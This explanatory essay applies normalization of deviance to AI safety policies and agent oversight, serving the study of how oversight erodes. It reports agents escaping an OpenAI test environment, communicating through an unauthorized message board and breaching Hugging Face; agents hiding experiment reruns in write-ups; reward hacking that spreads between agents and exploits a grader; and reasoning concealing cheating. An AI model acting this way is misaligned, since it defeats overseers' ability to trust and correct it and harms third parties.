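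But less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the junior-researcher threshold from its policy. A model now meets the threshold if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had previously used this to define the next threshold up. By April, an employee who thought that Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher was no longer saying that it met a threshold in the policy.

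Thiokol's engineers also moved their limit when the O-ring results reached it, because they believed the joint could tolerate the damage. Anthropic's stated reason had more to do with incentives. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because this would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. That candid admission is a reason to be cautious about conclusions that Anthropic reached by judgment under the old policy.

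### Commitments that weakened without explanation

Barkett and colleagues' test needs a record of policy revisions, which already partly exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. During the study, xAI and Google DeepMind each replaced its policy with a new version, and some commitments became weaker.

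| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It may show vetted outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | It will update safety cases through adversarial testing and new threat models | It may update them if monitoring makes this necessary |
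| Google DeepMind | One danger threshold is AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The threshold is research speeding up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors' risks | It may justify deployment by how little risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that a company can simplify a public document while making its internal practice stricter, and that the original commitment may have been a poor one. Without a log that explains the changes, an outsider can't tell whether either applies.

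The seemingly minor change to "historical rates" lets the baseline move. If AI research sped up by 20% a year, after four years it would be about 2.1 times as fast as at the start, which would cross the old threshold. But it would never be more than 20% faster than the year before, so a reviewer who took the previous year's rate as the historical one might never object.

Comparisons with competitors have a similar effect across an industry. If one company weakens its safeguards, the others can weaken theirs and still look no worse than the rest. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of relative standard in several companies' policies.

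Barkett and colleagues would expect normalization to produce the more permissive wording and the new provision about competitors. But the comparison covers only one revision by each of two companies, and it did not test whether the revisions followed competitive events. It is good evidence that the public commitments became weaker, but it does little to show why.

### Anthropic gives up its pause

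When Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Anthropic dropped that language in the third version, published on February 24, 2026, and explained the revision.

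Anthropic's main argument was that one company's pause would do little good if others carried on, because less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. For this reason, it now presents many of the stronger safeguards it had planned, such as protecting its models from theft by governments, as recommendations for the whole industry. It will keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do.

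The change was less sudden than it looked, because the old policy had always contained an exception. Williams and Freund trace how it grew:

| Version of the policy | When Anthropic could do less than planned |
|---|---|
| First | In an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was recklessly heading for imminent catastrophe |
| Second | If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
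| Third | By default, until other companies adopt stronger safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead |

A reader who compared each version only with the previous one might have found each change defensible, but what was a rare exception in the first version is the starting point in the third.

Williams and Freund raise several objections. Without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, because doing so would now damage its reputation less. A real pause would also have been a convincing warning to everyone else. Some people have lost trust in the company because it let them believe the promise was firmer than it was. Other developers, many of whom modeled their policies on Anthropic's, may now weaken their own. And if the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be campaigning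 harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more favorable view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not carry out. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each model added only a little risk, even when that was untrue. They also valued what Anthropic offered in return: a public list of safety goals, and a report every three to six months explaining the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead.

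These reports are useful to an overseer only if someone can check them. Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Its policy requires an outside reviewer to examine a report only if Anthropic has heavily redacted it and the model it covers is far above the policy's ordinary capability thresholds. A third party also reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but NASA, too, followed most of its procedures while its safety assurance weakened.

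This revision looks like normalization by Barkett and colleagues' test because it made the policy more permissive and Anthropic's main reason was what competitors were doing. But normalization in Vaughan's sense happens without people recognizing that they are giving anything up. Anthropic announced what it was giving up, and critics could argue with its reasons. People applying the test can therefore mistake an open decision to accept more risk for an unnoticed slide. Such a decision may still be wrong, but an overseer has a chance to object to it.

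### Three warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, meaning they could take actions on computers by themselves. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble on three earlier occasions.

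In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board through which agents were communicating without permission. The team also saw agents accessing the internet when they were not supposed to.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

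On July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out a piece of shared software. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the software offline, canceled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its developer. But the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again.

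OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data were affected. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing what its agents had done.

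OpenAI published two accounts on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), used "should" instead of "could". A reasonable team can miss a signal that could have led to action, but by writing "should" OpenAI conceded that its process had failed.

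### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped training and using the research model that had led the intrusion, and paused one stage of training on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

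OpenAI then changed how it monitors its models. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI already used automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehavior, but it had not run them on the tests involved in the incident. It now requires them whenever its more capable models use tools in tests or in the main kind of training that follows initial training. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the monitors should do well on this case.

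The most important change is a stopping rule. A severe alert now summons staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, the on-call staff could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas now they would have to show that the alert was mistaken. Thiokol's engineers thought the burden of proof should fall the same way on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

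The rule applies only to alerts that a person or program has classed as severe. NASA's managers avoided a requirement to resolve the foam loss of October 2002 by classifying it as less serious, and OpenAI's staff could avoid a pause in the same way. OpenAI says it is writing definitions of severity and clarifying who can stop work and who can approve a restart. An overseer would want to know how often staff downgrade alerts and whether anyone outside the research teams has to agree.

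She would also have trouble learning how OpenAI has organized its safety work. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Under Barkett and colleagues' test, the new rules would count as learning, since they are stricter and followed new safety information. But the May sighting and the June alarm were also safety information, and OpenAI doesn't describe tightening its rules comparably after either. It adopted the new rules only after its agents had harmed another company and the incident had become public. Because the test is based on published policies, it can't detect a warning that led to no revision.

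### Normalization, or reports that nobody connected

Much of the incident looks like an ordinary failure to connect reports. The people who led the response in July did not know that another team had seen the message board in May. They treated the outage as a security problem and fixed the flaw they found. Similarly, NASA closed a foam anomaly in 1983 because technicians had repaired the orbiter. In both cases, people dealt with the damage but not its cause. Failing to connect reports in this way is structural secrecy, which can cause an accident even when nobody has come to accept a departure from a standard.

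The decision on June 27 is the best candidate for normalization. Those responders knew about the message board and knew that the activity had spread through the network, but they let the test continue. They may have reasoned that a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, so the alarm was "in-family," in NASA's term. If staff had dismissed a series of similar alarms, each time because the last one had been harmless, that would be normalization of deviance. But OpenAI has described only one such decision and has not explained why staff made it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees.

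OpenAI also has not said how many alarms its staff had rightly dismissed that month, so it is hard to judge how careless the decision was. Without stopping the test, staff could easily have asked other teams whether anyone had seen the agents do this before, and the team from May could have told them.

By then, people already knew that agents might break out of a test. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a study of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the study described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they escaped from their test environments. The study should have made OpenAI's staff more alert, though repeated harmless escapes can also make the next one seem normal.

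Some evidence suggests that senior people had been warned. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI responded to the article by saying that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. But its own account of the incident confirms that the employees were right about the monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that staff had been raising security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

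If the emails are as the newspaper describes them, structural secrecy doesn't explain this part of the story, because the warning reached the executives. The emails alone don't show whether the executives understood the risk and put the schedule first, or thought the risk was small after years of testing models without a serious escape, which would fit normalization.

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently, and gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including their reasoning. But it asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. By then one team had already seen the message board, the on-call staff had let the test continue, and the responders to the outage had finished their repairs. This left OpenAI to investigate the decisions of its own staff, although the outside groups could study the agents' decisions in detail.

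## What changes when AI agents do the work and write the reports

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and left detailed records for investigators. People can closely study the records of one serious incident, but they can't do the same for everything that agents produce on an ordinary day.

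### More reports than people can check

Suppose a company's AI agents write 1,000 reports a month and its staff can check 400 of them. The agents' output doubles every six months, while the staff's capacity stays the same. Throughout, 3% of the reports are faulty, and the staff find every fault in the reports they check.

| Month | Reports | Checked | Share checked | Pass rate among checked reports | Faulty reports that nobody checks |
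|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 97% | 18 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 97% | 48 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 97% | 108 |
| 18 | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 97% | 228 |

An overseer who receives only the pass rate will see no change, even though the chance of catching a false report has fallen from 40% to 5%. Random checks would still give a good estimate of the overall error rate, but they would probably miss the one report in 8,000 that hides a disastrous flaw. To keep checking 40% of the reports, the staff would have to spend an eighth as long on each, which would cut a half-hour check to less than four minutes.

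The doubling time is invented, but agents are doing more work. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

### How closely people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless they told it not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong.

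That is plausible, but a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once she no longer approves each action, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so interruptions could rise even if she pays less attention. Also, 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which had nothing to do with safety. The interruptions are good evidence that people had not stopped supervising, but they don't show how many serious errors people caught.

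Less supervision may also have been reasonable. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Users rarely refused permission prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a 93% approval rate and attributed this to "approval fatigue". By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But many users had written standing rules that let commands run without a prompt, and these rules work like waivers with no expiry date.

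To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and show each one a single clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier, a second model that checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

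The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so to interpret the 89%, readers also need to know what share of safe commands it blocks. Still, the decline within a session is steep. It looks more like fatigue than normalization of deviance, because nobody had decided that dangerous commands were acceptable, but in both cases approval becomes poor evidence of safety.

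The classifier is now the default reviewer in most new Claude Code sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

People who review finished code may also be growing less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

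Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the code may have improved, since all the agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. Planting faults in the code could settle the question. If reviewers approve more changes over time but still catch as many planted faults, the code has probably improved.

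*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) started from the hypothesis that reviewers' comments would become perfunctory before approvals rose, which would have given overseers an early warning of careless reviewing. But no single fixed measure of language could track all reviewers, because some concentrate on naming and others on tests or documentation.

### Attacks that have not happened

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that sell AI agents. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, a trick called prompt injection. Companies still let models take consequential actions, and become less careful the longer nothing goes wrong. Rehberger writes that these companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security",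 a passage that Willison (2025) quotes with approval in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

A record without attacks is even weaker evidence of safety than a run of safe flights, because an attacker, unlike cold weather, can wait until an attack is worthwhile. Rehberger uses Vaughan's term loosely, though, because he measures deviance against what security researchers know about models rather than against a limit that the companies had set for themselves.

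The best reply to Rehberger would be evidence from deliberate attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test in July 2026 in which outside experts tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar safeguard. If each of the 72 injections counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the success rate against the Claude models is about 4%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who targeted the newer models might succeed more often.

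### Write-ups that hid the reruns

Agents also describe their own work, and some of their accounts are misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way to train AI. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

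Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely to occur by chance. If a method has no effect and its scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other runs. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

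The models were more candid in their working records, which showed that both had recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 had described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods, but Epoch's researchers still had to check every result.

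This was one task, and human researchers also rerun experiments until they get a result they like. But Epoch saw the reruns only because it had the records. An overseer who received just the write-ups would have been misled much as Jesse Moore was by his O-ring briefing.

### How accepted cheating spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. In 17 experiments, planned and recorded in advance, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to write code that special-cased the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

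Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments the record labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

| What the agent saw | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 82% |
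| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, so small differences between rows mean little. But a third of agents cheated even after seeing a reviewer reject the cheat, compared with 7% of agents working alone in an earlier experiment. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests deleting such cheats from the record, but has not tested this.

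Official acceptance made the biggest difference, as it had with the O-rings. One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. When agents working alone read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents could not meet the requirement honestly, much like the US Army companies that had more required training than days to do it in, but unlike the companies, they had explicit permission to say so.

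Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model had readily copied teammates' cheats in another study. All the problems were programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

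A larger example arose by accident at Google DeepMind. Import AI (2026) describes a run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the program that graded the answers, and its trick for exploiting the flaw spread through a shared library. Within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34.

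An overseer who saw only the total would have read this as complete success. A chart of the solution rate would have helped, because the rate suddenly about doubled even though the remaining problems were presumably harder. But she would have had to look at it within half an hour, whereas more than four years passed between the first O-ring erosion and the loss of *Challenger*.

### Memory and dissent

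Leon Ray was still at Marshall when tests confirmed his early objection to the booster joint. An AI agent, by contrast, usually begins a task with only its training, its instructions and the files it can open. If those files contain last month's accepted work but not the reason for the original limit, the agent is like a newcomer who has never met anyone who remembers that reason.

Forgetting can also help, because a new agent does not inherit its predecessor's habits. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

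A company can also easily put the original standard, and the reasons for it, in every agent's instructions. But Vaid's agents could all see the rule against cheating, so a written standard is not enough when the record shows that the company accepts something else.

Some agents still dissent, but their dissent may have little effect. According to tbreak, about 24% of agents in the DeepMind study acted as whistleblowers. They audited false solutions, warned others and filed complaints, but could not enforce the rules. Vaid found that the same warning worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat. In teams whose record had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning, 12 of 80 cheated, and after two, only 2 did.

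An agent's objection should reach somebody who can act on it before the work is approved. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies answer safety objections in writing and pass them up through a channel separate from the managers under pressure to release a product. They were writing about human staff, but agents' objections could go through the same channel. It would need a good filter, since thousands of agents could raise more false alarms than people could answer.

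### Reviewers with the same blind spots

AI reviewers are an obvious way to make up for the shortage of human ones, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the author has had the same training. If the model has a fact wrong or tends to overlook an assumption, the author will make the mistake and the reviewer will probably accept it.

Suppose an AI author makes 100 mistakes, and each reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes it can recognize. If the reviewers can recognize all 100 and their errors are independent, 20 mistakes survive one review and about one survives three. Now suppose the reviewers run on the same model as the author, and 30 of the mistakes are of a kind that model always gets wrong. Every reviewer misses those 30, so 44 mistakes survive one review and about 31 survive three. The overseer sees three approvals in both cases, and NASA's flight readiness reviews had a similar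 weakness.

How often this happens is uncertain, and agents that share a model don't necessarily share every error. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the workers and still rejected all but one of the cheats. It was asked to judge conduct that the model could recognize as cheating, even though the model also did it. A reviewer on the same model may therefore be good at catching broken rules but poor at catching sincere mistakes, which are the kind normalization of deviance produces.

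Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misconduct may also be correlated across copies of a model that meet the same circumstances. A reviewer that reads the reporting agent's notes and messages is more likely to go wrong with it than one that starts from the raw data.

Using a different model or a person as the reviewer should help, but even very different reviewers make some of the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. An overseer who measures reviewers with planted errors should also have a different model or a person invent them, since the reviewing model may leave out the errors it can't detect.

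### What agents make easier to check

Some checks on AI agents could be much stronger than those in human organizations. Nobody recorded what Mulloy was thinking on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, but Epoch could read its agents' reasoning as they decided to rerun their experiments. Such records don't always reveal a model's intent, however. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model during training for reasoning that revealed cheating. Under strong training, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. Overseers should therefore be wary of these records when a developer has trained its models to keep signs of misconduct out of them.

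Agents' work is also repeatable. Vaid could give the same problem to hundreds of agents and change only one label, whereas nobody can rerun the Thiokol teleconference with a better chart. An overseer could use this to check whether an AI reviewer's standards are slipping. Every month, she would give the reviewer the same set of, say, 200 old reports, some with known faults. A person would soon recognize the reports, but a fresh agent would not, unless they were in its notes or training data. If the reviewer began to approve more of the faulty reports, she would know that its standards had slipped, even if nobody had changed the written standard.

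AI agents can also make it practical to redo whole pieces of work routinely. An inspector who has no time to repeat an audit team's risk assessment could have several agents repeat it overnight, preferably using different models and without seeing the team's answer. She would then review only the points where the assessments differed.

This works best when answers are easy to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that the tests on which agents have made progress mostly involve narrow tasks with easily checked answers, while much of AI research does not. Agents also remain unreliable at some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

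### No long record yet

Nobody has followed an organization run by AI agents over a period of years, whereas NASA accepted foam strikes for more than two decades. Vaid's agents worked for at most a few rounds, and DeepMind's false solutions appeared in less than half an hour. Yu and colleagues had up to 207 days of data, but it was about human reviewers.

Over years, the slide could be slower than these experiments suggest, because developers keep replacing their models and a new model may not have the old one's habits. It could also be faster if new models learn from work that earlier agents got accepted. Vaid considers it an open question whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set does lasting harm. To answer it, someone would need to keep the original standards and a sample of the earliest accepted work out of the agents' reach, and compare later work with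 both.
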